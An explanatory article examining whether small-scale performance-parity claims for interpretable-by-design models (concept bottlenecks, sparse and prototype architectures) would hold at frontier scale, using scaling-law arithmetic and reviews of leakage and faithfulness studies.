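# Extrapolating small-scale parity claims for interpretable-by-design architectures to frontier models

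## What a parity claim says and how it can change with scale

A neural network is interpretable by design when its builders constrain its structure or training so that people can understand at least part of its computation. Ordinary networks, including the language models behind chatbots, have no such constraint. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the network performs its task, and nobody decides what any one weight is for. Developers of interpretable designs often make a parity claim, which says that the constrained model performs as well as its dense baseline (the ordinary model without the constraint) within some margin, stated or not. Nearly all such claims come from small models. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date, take millions of times more computation to train. Whether parity would hold at that scale depends on what the developers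 held equal when they measured it and on how the gap between the two models changes as both grow.

### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

Courts in the United States use a proprietary program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again after release. It uses more than 130 factors, and outsiders cannot inspect the formula. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, compares it with a model made of three if-then rules about a person's age and number of past crimes. A judge can read the rules in a few seconds, and they predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS does.

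The three-rule model is interpretable by design. COMPAS requires post-hoc interpretability, which tries to explain a finished model that wasn't built to be readable. The news organisation ProPublica tried this by building a simple linear model to imitate COMPAS. It found that the imitation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that an imitation can reproduce a model's predictions while using quite different inputs. Age and criminal history both correlate with race, so COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations.

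Language models pose the same problem on a larger scale. They are usually thought to store information in superposition, meaning that they represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. A single neuron can therefore take part in many unrelated features. Researchers try to separate these features after training with tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's internal activity into many rarely active features. A feature found this way may describe the activity well but play no part in producing the model's answer.

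Designs that avoid this detour fall into four families. Sparse models force most of their weights to zero, so a reader can trace the few connections that remain. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models whose neurons have a few dozen connections each instead of the usual thousands. Modular models consist of separate parts, only some of which run on a given input, in the hope that each part has a job one can name. Prototype models store examples from their training data and classify a new input by its similarity to them. Concept bottleneck models have a layer that describes the input in named concepts, and they compute their output from that layer.

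In any of these families, a good score doesn't show that the readable part produced it. Information can reach the output through a bypass, meaning any route that avoids the readable part. A model with a wide enough bypass will match its baseline because the two are effectively the same model.

### The dispute over a trade-off

Rudin argues more broadly that a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a "myth". The case is strongest for structured data, where each input (an age, a count of arrests) is already meaningful. There, deep networks and other complex classifiers often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. Interpretability can even raise accuracy, because people who understand a model notice problems in their data. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records dating as far back as the 1890s.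 On a fixed dataset, the competing algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, correcting the data and rerunning the process.

Rudin concludes from this that nobody should deploy a black box for decisions that deeply affect lives without first proving that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this rule. Under it, a credible parity claim would be enough to block deployment of the black box.

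The opposing assumption is that a model bound to human-meaningful structure must perform worse. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from Guide Labs, which develops bottleneck models, blames this assumption for the standard practice of training the most capable model possible and reverse-engineering it later. The assumption has some basis, because a constraint only removes candidates from the set of possible models. The best model that satisfies the constraint therefore cannot outperform the best model overall, but the difference could be negligible. Rudin also points out that a well-known chart of the trade-off, in a programme announcement from DARPA, the US defence research agency, is not based on data.

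However, Rudin's evidence transfers poorly to language models because text reaches a model as tokens (words or pieces of words), without the ready-made meaningful features that let simple classifiers match the accuracy of more complex ones. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define in computer vision, where deep learning brought large gains, but maintains that designers can build some forms of it into vision models without losing accuracy. Neither side's general argument settles whether the same is true for language models, so it has to be measured.

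### Loss and scaling laws

The usual measure is loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A loss of 3.0 nats means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 20, because e³ is about 20. That 20 is the model's perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, and treats it as equivalent to loss.

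In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), of Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. Two models with equal loss therefore predict text equally well, but they might still diverge after further training.

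Comparing two models' losses is also of little use unless both are tested on the same text. Guide Labs' small ordinary models score roughly 2.6 to 3.4 nats on web text. GPT-4 scores about 0.91 on OpenAI's main evaluation set, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Most of that difference comes from the test text rather than the models, because OpenAI's text is from its own codebase and code is far more predictable than prose.

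A scaling law is a fitted curve that gives loss as a function of training compute, parameters (the weights) or data. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. To find points for the curve they often run an IsoFLOP sweep, in which they hold training compute fixed and vary the size of the model. On a fixed budget a very large model can train on only a few tokens, while a very small one trains on many but lacks the capacity to profit from them. Loss is lowest somewhere in between. Guide Labs ran sweeps at four budgets for each type of model, with four to six model sizes per budget, and fitted a line through the lowest points. For ordinary autoregressive models, which predict one token after another, the result was

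loss = a × C^(−0.060)

where C is training compute and a is a constant. This is a very flat curve. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 4%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 13%.

### Equal in what?

The claim that a model "performs as well as the baseline" is incomplete without saying what the two models had in common. They can have the same number of parameters, number of training tokens, training compute, wall-clock training time or cost of use. A constrained model can match the baseline when one of these is held equal but do much worse when another is.

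Parameter count is probably the most ambiguous basis for comparison, though it looks like the simplest. In a sparse model most of the weights are zeros, so the result depends on whether one counts them. OpenAI found that at a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes a model easier to interpret and less capable. In a bottleneck model, the constraint adds parameters. The concept module in Guide Labs' design holds about 89% of all parameters at the 10-million scale but only about 4% at 8 billion. At the smaller scale, a baseline that matches the constrained model's total size is therefore much larger than one that matches its backbone (the model without the module), and the two comparisons could easily lead to different conclusions.

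Training two models on the same number of tokens is also different from giving them the same compute, because total training compute is the compute per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose a readable layer raises the compute per token by 10%. If both models train on the same text, the constrained one uses 10% more compute. If both get the same compute, the constrained one trains on about 9% fewer tokens. A developer can honestly report either comparison, but the first makes the constrained model look better because it gets more compute.

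Wall-clock time depends on hardware as well as the amount of arithmetic. AI chips are fastest at multiplying full blocks of numbers, so a model with zeros scattered through its weights may run slowly even if it needs few operations in principle. The cost of using a model is separate from the cost of training it, since a company trains a model once and then runs it for millions of people. OpenAI says dense models are fundamentally more efficient to deploy than its own sparse models.

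Published comparisons sometimes match models on one quantity while another varies widely. Guide Labs compares its largest model, Steerling-8B, with open models of similar parameter count that used roughly 2 to 16 times more training compute, and reports average benchmark scores within about 10% of theirs. The compute difference counts in Steerling's favour, but the comparison cannot isolate the interpretability constraint's effect on performance because the models also differ in data and training method. Isolating that effect requires training the same model with and without the constraint, on the same data and with the same compute.

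### Turning a loss gap into a compute cost

Even a loss gap as small as 1% should be judged by how many times more training compute the constrained model needs to reach the baseline's loss. This multiple is the interpretability cost, which some sources call the interpretability tax.

Take the exponent of −0.060 and assume that both models follow curves of that slope. If the constrained model's loss is higher by a fraction g, extra compute has to bring it down by a factor of 1 + g. Since loss falls so slowly with compute, the required multiple is

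cost = (1 + g)^(1/0.060) = (1 + g)^16.7

For a gap of 1%, this gives 1.01^16.7, or about 1.18, so the constrained model needs about 18% more compute to catch up. A gap of 3% gives about 1.64, and a gap of 10% gives about 4.9. A factor of 1.64 is an inconvenience in a small experiment, but it could be enough to prevent a training run that would fill a data centre for months.

These numbers can also be compared with the pace of the field. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, needing 1.18 times as much compute amounts to about five weeks of growth, and needing 1.64 times as much amounts to a little under four months. The loss gap can be compared directly with how fast loss has been falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the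 AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. On a loss of 0.9, a 1% gap is 0.009, or about five months of OpenAI's progress at the old pace and about three weeks at the new one.

The simple formula lets loss fall towards zero as compute grows, but real text contains some unpredictability that no model can remove. Scaling laws often include a floor for this reason, and Guide Labs' fit for ordinary autoregressive models places it at 1.857 nats. Only the part of the loss above the floor responds to compute, so closing a gap of fixed size takes a larger multiple of compute as the models improve. Suppose the constrained model always trails by 0.03 nats. At a loss of 3.0, that is a 1% gap, and the constrained model needs 1.18 times the compute to match the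 baseline, as before. If we add the floor but keep the curve equally steep at that point, the multiple rises to about 1.7 by the time the baseline reaches 2.2 nats, which takes roughly 2,000 times more compute. So when a developer reports that the gap "stays constant" in nats, the multiple of compute needed to close it may still be rising.

### The distance to frontier scale

A typical small study of an interpretable architecture uses roughly 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOPs per training run. Guide Labs' sweeps range from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

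Only estimates are available for the largest training runs, because developers rarely publish their compute totals. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Newer models may have used more compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOPs for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

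Epoch AI's figure is five million times 10²⁰ FLOPs. In Guide Labs' sweeps, the largest compute budget is about 50 times the smallest, and Grok 4 took about 1.6 million times the largest. Steerling-8B itself, which is exceptionally large for an interpretable design, took 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs, and Grok 4 took more than 6,000 times as much.

### How a gap can develop

Over such a distance, the compute overhead of interpretability can stay proportionally constant, shrink, or grow. It stays constant if the two scaling curves have the same slope, so that the constrained model needs, say, 1.64 times the baseline's compute at every size. It shrinks if the constrained model's loss falls faster than the baseline's, as might happen when a readable layer of fixed size becomes a trivial part of a large network. It grows if the constraint blocks something that large models rely on more than small ones do,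 with superposition the obvious candidate.

Results at a single model size cannot distinguish these. For example, three constrained designs could each have a loss 3% above its baseline at 10²⁰ FLOPs and differ only in their scaling exponents. The baseline's exponent is −0.060 in every case. The table extrapolates each design down to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and up to 5 × 10²⁶, using the simple curve without a floor.

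| Course of the cost | Exponent of the constrained model | Loss gap at 10¹⁹ | Loss gap at 10²⁰ | Loss gap at 5 × 10²⁶ | Interpretability cost at 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | −0.058 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 6.2% | 2.8 |
| Constant | −0.060 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.64 |
| Shrinking | −0.062 | 3.5% | 3.0% | about 0% | about 1.0 |

A study that trained only at 10²⁰ would report the same result for all three designs, even though at frontier scale one adds nothing to the cost of training and another nearly triples it.

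A further measurement at a tenth of the compute, 10¹⁹, separates the designs only slightly. Neighbouring rows of the table differ there by half a percentage point, or about 0.015 nats on a loss near 3. The exponents are also hard to estimate this precisely. Guide Labs' 90% confidence interval for its ordinary autoregressive models runs from −0.062 to −0.058, which is the whole range of the table.

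## Concept bottlenecks in image classifiers

Since 2020, researchers have claimed parity for concept bottleneck models on image classification, first on datasets of ten to forty thousand images and later on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories. The best models usually trail their baselines by a few percentage points of accuracy or less. Much of the later work tests whether the concepts are responsible for that accuracy, and the results are mostly unfavourable.

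### From image to concepts to label

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) resizes one layer in ordinary image networks so that it has one neuron per concept. For knee X-rays, the concepts are ten features that radiologists already assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The first part of the network, g, computes a score for each concept from the image x. The second part, f, computes the answer, here the severity of osteoarthritis, from those scores alone, so the full prediction is f(g(x)).

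Training involves two losses, which here measure errors about images rather than text. The concept loss compares the scores with concept labels that people gave to the training images, and the task loss compares the final answer with the correct one. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways. For an "independent" model they trained g on the images and f on the human concept labels, and connected the two only afterwards. For a "sequential" model they trained g first and then trained f on the scores that g produced. For a "joint" model they trained both parts at once to minimise

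task loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary network.

The split lets a person correct the model while using it. If g gives a high score for a bone spur but the radiologist sees only an imaging artefact, she can overwrite the score, and f recomputes the severity. When Koh and colleagues simulated this by filling in the true values of two concepts, the root mean square error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Corrections help only if f uses each score as a measure of the concept it is named after. In a joint X-ray model with a very small λ, replacing the scores with the true values made the predictions slightly worse.

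On 36,369 X-rays, the baseline had an error of 0.441. The joint and sequential models both reached 0.418 and the independent model 0.435, so the bottleneck did not increase the error. The second test used CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that is also used to compare prototype models. With 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, the joint model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, against 17.5% for the baseline. The sequential and independent models misidentified about 24%. Koh and colleagues call all of these results comparable to the baseline, although the sequential and independent models misidentified nearly 40% more birds than the baseline did.

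### Scaling up to ImageNet

Labelling every training image with concepts takes a lot of work. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues automated it in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). They used the language model GPT-3 to list the features of each category as concepts, and CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image, to estimate which concepts each image showed. They then trained a layer on top of an already trained image network (the backbone) to reproduce CLIP's ratings. A final layer used an average of 25 to 35 concepts to predict each category.

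With 4,505 concepts, their model classified 71.95% of ImageNet pictures correctly, against 76.13% for the unconstrained network. The gap was 2.4 percentage points on the bird photographs and 4.9 on Places365, a collection of scenes. The concepts account for only part of the loss on ImageNet, since an ordinary network with an equally sparse final layer but no concepts scored 74.35%.

Newer models score much higher. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) convert trained classifiers into concept bottleneck models, using 20,000 common English words as the concepts. Their best model reaches 86.4% on ImageNet, compared with 87.5% for the classifier it was converted from.

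The results cover about 40 converted networks, so they give some idea of how the gap changes as the backbone improves. The bottleneck lowers accuracy by 2.2 points for ResNet-50, an older network, and by 1.1 points for the strongest network. The drop is smaller for the strongest network because it made fewer errors before conversion. In both cases, the bottleneck increases the number of errors by about 9%. Across thirteen networks with published scores before and after conversion, the increase ranges from about 8% to 14%, without a clear trend.

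Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, report a similar pattern on a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Their accuracy gap falls from 1.2 points with a ResNet to 0.4 with a much stronger backbone, while the relative increase in errors goes only from 14% to 12%. Whether the gap shrinks or stays roughly constant therefore depends on the unit. Neither study expresses the gap as training compute, and that figure would mean little for these designs, because the readable layer adds little compute to an already trained network and leaves that network as opaque as before.

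### What else a concept score contains

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, which can carry more information than whether the concept is present. Researchers call this leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a concept layer to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and a second network to tell from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. None of the images showed a four or a five, so both concepts were always false. A predictor with only that information would be right half the time, but the second network was right 69% of the time.

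This happens because a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, so it varies with the general shape of the digit. Leakage can occur even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues also drew random boundaries through the space of possible images and treated each one as a concept. The scores for 100 such concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 92% accuracy, compared with 99% for a network that used the pixels directly. Yes-or-no values for the same concepts still gave 78%, so rounding the scores reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

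Joint training makes the problem worse, because the task loss trains g to put useful information into the scores. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) retrained the X-ray models with a single concept in the bottleneck. With only the tenth concept, the joint model had an error of 0.44, while a predictor that used the concept's true value had an error of 0.80. Using all ten concepts lowered the joint model's error only to 0.42, so the single score already contained nearly all the information the model used. The sequential and independent models had single-concept errors of 0.75 and 0.79, close to the error of the predictor that used the true value.

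### Random words

Many recent bottlenecks have a simpler flaw. Tapli and colleagues point out that in designs such as Oikarinen's, the backbone's features are multiplied by one weight matrix to give concept scores, which are multiplied by a second to give category scores. The product of two matrices is another matrix, so the model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier on the backbone, whatever the concepts are called. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, or with terms from Roman law, accuracy on the 100-category test stayed above 85%.

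Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove how many concepts this takes. Suppose the backbone describes an image with d numbers, and the concept layer consists of k random combinations of them. A linear classifier on the random layer can then imitate any linear classifier on the backbone with an expected squared error of at most

constant × (1 − k/d)

and with no error at all once k reaches d. ResNet-50 has a d of 2,048, less than half the number of concepts that Oikarinen and colleagues used on ImageNet. Their sparse final layer restricts the effect, since the proof assumes that every category can draw on every concept. But the result has an awkward consequence for scaling. A harder task calls for a longer list of concepts, and a longer list makes parity easier to reach even if the concepts are meaningless.

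*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) confirms the pattern in experiments with bottlenecks added to already trained networks. Learned concepts were only marginally more accurate than the same number of random ones.

The 86.4% result is open to the same doubt. According to Sammani and colleagues' algebra, the word list enters their model as a single matrix in front of the original classifier. This matrix contains the correlations between the dimensions of the word vectors, and if it is the identity matrix, the model is the same as the original classifier. Twenty thousand random vectors, spread evenly in all directions, would give nearly a multiple of the identity, so they should score about as well as the English words.

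### Fewer concepts per decision

One remedy is to limit how many concepts can influence each category. Srivastava and colleagues compared models at an average of five concepts per category, few enough for a person to check. They also averaged each model's accuracy over six limits from 5 to 30. Their own model, VLG-CBM, gets its concept labels from an object detector.

| Concept layer | Birds, 5 concepts | Birds, average | ImageNet, 5 concepts | ImageNet, average |
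|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.9% | 73.4% | 41.5% | 62.0% |
| Label-free (Oikarinen's method) | 53.5% | 69.1% | 60.3% | 67.9% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.8% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.0% |

Limiting the number of concepts separates meaningful concepts from random ones on ImageNet. But on bird images, a random layer limited to five concepts still beats the label-free method by 15 points, probably because the backbone had already learned to distinguish the same 200 species.

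VLG-CBM's lead is suspect. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that its detector looks for a concept only in pictures of the categories assigned to that concept in advance, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the category. When they replaced the concepts with random words, the model still came close to the unconstrained network's accuracy on birds while using only one or two concepts per prediction. Accuracy dropped substantially once they checked every picture for every concept.

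Their alternative takes its concepts from the backbone itself, using a sparse autoencoder to extract candidate features. GPT-4.1 names these features and labels about a thousand images for each. When an average of five concepts account for 95% of a category's score, the model reaches 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for the unconstrained network. On birds the figures are 73.7% and 76.7%. This improves on Oikarinen's result by matching its accuracy with far fewer concepts. Some leakage remains. De Santis and colleagues found that random words still do much better than chance, and that on birds they do about as well as real concepts once ten or more can contribute.

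As another remedy, Tapli and colleagues broke the chain of matrices by inserting a non-linear step before the concept scores. Replacing the concepts with random strings then lowered accuracy on the 100-category test by about 25 points, to roughly 60%, where guessing would give 1%. The model therefore depends on its concepts more than before, but not entirely.

### Measuring leakage, or allowing it

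*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best any predictor could achieve from the true concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses two other published measures. One is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the concept's true value does, and the other makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises excess information during training and reports less leakage without a loss of accuracy.

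A low leakage score is weak evidence on its own. In *Measuring What Matters*, a design called ECBM scores almost zero because it predicts the label from the image, bypassing its concepts completely. Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) finds heavy leakage in VLG-CBM on photographs of faces but little or none on birds, although De Santis and colleagues used random words to expose leakage on birds.

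Other researchers accept the extra information. A list of concepts is rarely complete, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage may then be necessary for a model that is both accurate and open to correction. Designers can also add an explicit side channel from the image to the answer. Koh and colleagues had already considered this and warned that when a person corrects a concept, the side channel may still carry the model's original estimate of it, so the correction may not take full effect.

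Concept embedding models have a channel of this kind. They attach a vector to each concept in addition to its score, and compute the label from the vectors. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured how much passes through it. One such model identified 76.9% of the birds, while a classifier using only its displayed scores identified 69.7%. They then blurred the body part that a concept describes. The predicted species changed in 19% of cases, but the concept's score fell by an average of only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a user watching the scores would have had almost no warning.

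### The accuracy that remains

Saralajew and colleagues also estimated how accurate a bird classifier can be if it relies on the concepts alone. They trained classifiers only on the concepts that human annotators had marked in each photograph. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, about half the accuracy of the usual bottleneck models. A concept-only classifier could exceed this figure, because a single person annotated each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and yes-or-no labels omit the degree to which an image shows a concept.

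The standard training labels make the gap easy to overlook. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the annotations by majority vote, so every crow is labelled as having black wings, even in a photograph that hides them. These labels agree with the individual annotations only about 82% of the time, yet models predict them with at least 95% accuracy. Models most likely do this by recognising the species first and then inferring its typical features.

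To prevent this leakage, Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, with separate features for each concept and no training on species. A classifier using its concept scores identified 43% of the birds, compared with 72% when the concept layer used a standard backbone that processed the whole image. Some of the accuracy was lost because some real concepts don't fit in a small patch. Even in this model, concepts about the body, wings and tail often responded to the bird's head, which is the best clue to its species. With labels specific to each photograph, the model relied less on the head, but accuracy fell to 25%.

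The X-ray results are better evidence for concept bottlenecks. Radiologists define the severity grade by the same kinds of features that serve as concepts, and Margeloiu and colleagues found that the ten true concepts predict it with an error of only 0.16. Koh's independent model is especially informative because its second stage trained only on human labels, so it could not learn a hidden code in the scores. It still matched the baseline, with an error of 0.435 against 0.441. This is fairly good evidence that a model can predict through a readable layer without losing accuracy when experts can supply a nearly complete list of concepts. ImageNet has no such list. The parity results there show that adding a concept layer reduces accuracy only slightly, but since random concepts can give similar results, they don't show that the model bases its decisions on the concepts it displays.

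## Prototype models, from bird photographs to language

Prototype models compare each new input with training examples that a person can look at, so they need no list of named concepts. The best-known prototype model, ProtoPNet, classifies photographs. In 2026 two groups built language models with prototypes, and both reported that their designs scale well. Neither has shown that the performance lost by using prototypes stays level or shrinks as models grow.

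### How ProtoPNet identifies a bird

Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That* and trained it on the CUB bird photographs.

An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and describes each patch with a few hundred numbers. ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes for each species, and each prototype is a list of numbers of the same length. The model measures the distance d between a prototype and every patch, and converts it into a similarity score:

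score = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant. The score is high when d is close to zero and approaches zero as d grows. For each prototype, the model keeps only the best match in the photograph. It then multiplies the scores by weights, adds them up for each species and picks the species with the highest total. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head matched a stored woodpecker head with a score of 6.5, and its wing matched a stored wing with a score of 4.4.

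During training, two extra loss terms pull each photograph towards a prototype of its own species and push it away from those of other species. Chen and colleagues then replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training photograph of that species, so that every prototype can be shown as a picture. Finally, they readjust the weights so that the model relies less on evidence against a species.

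They compared ProtoPNet with its baseline for six image networks, using photographs cropped to the bird.

| Image network | Baseline accuracy | ProtoPNet accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |

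Chen and colleagues call these accuracies comparable, but the prototypes raised accuracy only for the two weakest networks and lowered it for the other four. Six networks on one small dataset can't establish a pattern, but if the prototype layer does hold back strong networks more than weak ones, it would be a bad candidate for scaling up. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, about the same as the best models of the time, but this required running three networks.

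### Whether the matches look alike to people

ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if people also see a resemblance between patches that get a high similarity score. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that patches can get a high score when they look different to people, and a low score when they look alike.

In their first experiment they added noise too faint for people to notice, changing pixel values by at most 8 on a scale of 255. A prototype of a bird's head, which had correctly matched the head in a test photograph, now matched the bird's stomach with an even higher score. The network still identified the species correctly, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed that the explanation no longer made sense.

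In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which could happen without a deliberate attack when images come from different sources. At test time, the similarity scores for those species were much lower for the original photographs than for compressed versions, although the two look nearly the same to a person. The network had learned to use compression artefacts as a clue to the species, while its explanation still pointed at a part of the bird. Training against such disturbances made the explanations more robust but reduced accuracy, and the original comparison with the baseline does not include this reduction.

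*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) gives examples of prototypes that point to irrelevant background. Chen and colleagues had noticed background prototypes too, and proposed removing them automatically. ProtoPNet's display can hide the problem because it draws a rectangle around the active area. Davoodi and colleagues found cases where the rectangle included part of the subject even though all the activity was in the background.

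Even when a prototype is on the right part of the bird, the user can't tell whether colour, shape or texture produced the match. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore offers a method for explaining the prototypes after training, which adds post-hoc interpretability to a model designed to do without it. ProtoPNet classifies images using only its similarity scores, but like the concept scores that leak information, these can reflect features that the user doesn't see.

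### Prototypes in place of attention

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) uses prototypes for a different purpose, in place of self-attention. In an ordinary transformer, self-attention moves information between tokens by comparing each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. The Prototype Transformer uses 32 communication channels in each layer instead. Each channel has a prototype, which here is a list of numbers learned in training that doesn't correspond to any stored example.

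A token "writes" to the channels in proportion to its similarity to their prototypes. Each channel holds a weighted average of what earlier tokens have written. At position i, the content of channel k is

c_k = Σ β_k^(i−j) · w_k(j) · v(j) / Σ β_k^(i−j) · w_k(j)

where both sums run over the earlier positions j. Here v(j) is the information that token j sends, w_k(j) is the share of it that goes to channel k, and β_k is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly old information fades. The token at position i then "reads" a mixture of the channels, again according to its similarity to the prototypes. The model can update each average as a new token arrives, so the total work grows only in proportion to the text's length.

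The design should also encourage each channel to specialise, because the average would blur two unrelated subjects together if they shared a channel. Yordanov and colleagues found channels that respond to words about women, to New Zealand and to COVID-19.

They trained models at two sizes on educational web pages. The smaller model has 6 layers and 12.2 million parameters and trained on 18,000 documents. The larger has 12 layers, each twice as wide, which implies roughly 40 to 50 million parameters, and trained on 339,000 documents from a collection of 250 million tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, even ten passes over that collection would take less than 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Training Grok 4 took more than 500 million times as much compute.

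The baselines are a transformer in the style of Meta's LLaMA and two other designs whose compute grows linearly with text length, Mamba and DeltaNet. The table compares the larger models. Each model received further training on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. The Elo ratings come from a language model that judged pairs of generated texts.

| Measure | LLaMA-style | Mamba | Prototype Transformer | DeltaNet |
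|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 25.8 | 26.5 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| GLUE average | 71.6 | 68.6 | 67.6 | 64.5 |
| Elo rating of generated text | 975 | 1,042 | 1,021 | 962 |

The Prototype Transformer beats the LLaMA-style model only in the judged texts, where its 46-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. Yordanov and colleagues argue that the linear designs are a fairer comparison, and the Prototype Transformer ranks between the two. It is therefore a respectable linear model, but it doesn't reach parity with the ordinary transformer.

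### The evidence for "scales well"

The claim that the Prototype Transformer scales well rests mainly on a comparison at two model sizes. Its perplexity was 15.0% higher than the LLaMA-style model's at the small size and 14.3% higher at the larger one. Yordanov and colleagues describe this as maintaining or even improving its relative performance. The change of 0.7 percentage points is too small to show improvement, since elsewhere they treat a 0.7% difference between two versions of their own model as normal variation between runs.

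The result also looks less favourable when measured in compute. The perplexities imply a loss gap of 0.140 nats at the small size and 0.134 at the larger one. But the baseline's loss fell from 4.37 to 3.25 nats, so the gap grew from 3.2% of the loss to 4.1%. With the exponent of −0.060 from Guide Labs' scaling law, the interpretable model would need about 1.7 times the baseline's compute to match its loss at the small size, and about 2.0 times at the larger one. The exponent comes from much larger training runs and is only a rough guide here, but the calculation gives no sign that this multiplier shrinks with scale.

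Longer texts are a clearer problem. When the small LLaMA-style model could use 2,048 tokens of context instead of 256, its perplexity fell from 78.7 to 61.9. Yordanov and colleagues acknowledge that their own design scales poorly with context length, probably because all the information a token receives from the preceding text has to fit into a few channels. Doubling the number of channels helped somewhat. Doubling the width of the model helped more, and with that change perplexity fell from 91.6 to 70.2. They expect larger models to have enough capacity for longer contexts, but their larger model used only 512 tokens. This limitation matters because computation that grows linearly with text length is most useful on long texts.

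Which model is faster also depends on what is held equal. The small Prototype Transformer needs about 16% fewer operations per training example than the LLaMA-style model, but it trains two to three times more slowly because software for ordinary attention is highly optimised. When processing text, it becomes faster than the LLaMA-style model at around 32,000 tokens.

### What the channels explain

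The Prototype Transformer's channels are the only route between different positions in the text. Without them, it could predict the next token only from the current one, so it needs its prototypes to use earlier text. But the prototypes determine only where information goes. The information itself is an unlabelled list of 256 numbers in the larger model, so knowing that a token wrote to the "women" channel doesn't reveal what it wrote.

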